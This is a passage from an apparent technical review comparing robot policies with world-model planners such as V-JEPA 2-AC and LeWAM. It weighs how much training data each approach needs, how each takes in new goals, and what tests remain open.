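Comparing how much data each approach needs is just as difficult. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* reports that the model adapts to a new robot with fewer than 200 examples, in addition to its earlier training. S-JEPA used about as many recordings from the robot arm it was tested on, while V-JEPA 2-AC used none from its test arm but had already trained on a large amount of video from elsewhere. A fair comparison would have to count all the earlier training data as well as the examples from the new robot.

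Both approaches can take a new goal without retraining, but a sentence describing the goal is easier to supply to a policy than the picture a planner usually needs, which may not exist yet. The evidence that planners cope better with unfamiliar goals and layouts comes mainly from simulation, including the random Push-T goals above and the new mazes that only Sobal and colleagues' planner could solve. On real robots, planning with V-JEPA 2-AC was sensitive to camera position.

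LeWAM would allow a cleaner test because the same trained model can either act directly or plan. Running it both ways on one robot, with the same goal images and time limit, would isolate the effect of planning. Fu and colleagues have made that comparison only in simulation, and list unfamiliar objects, camera positions and contacts among the remaining tests.
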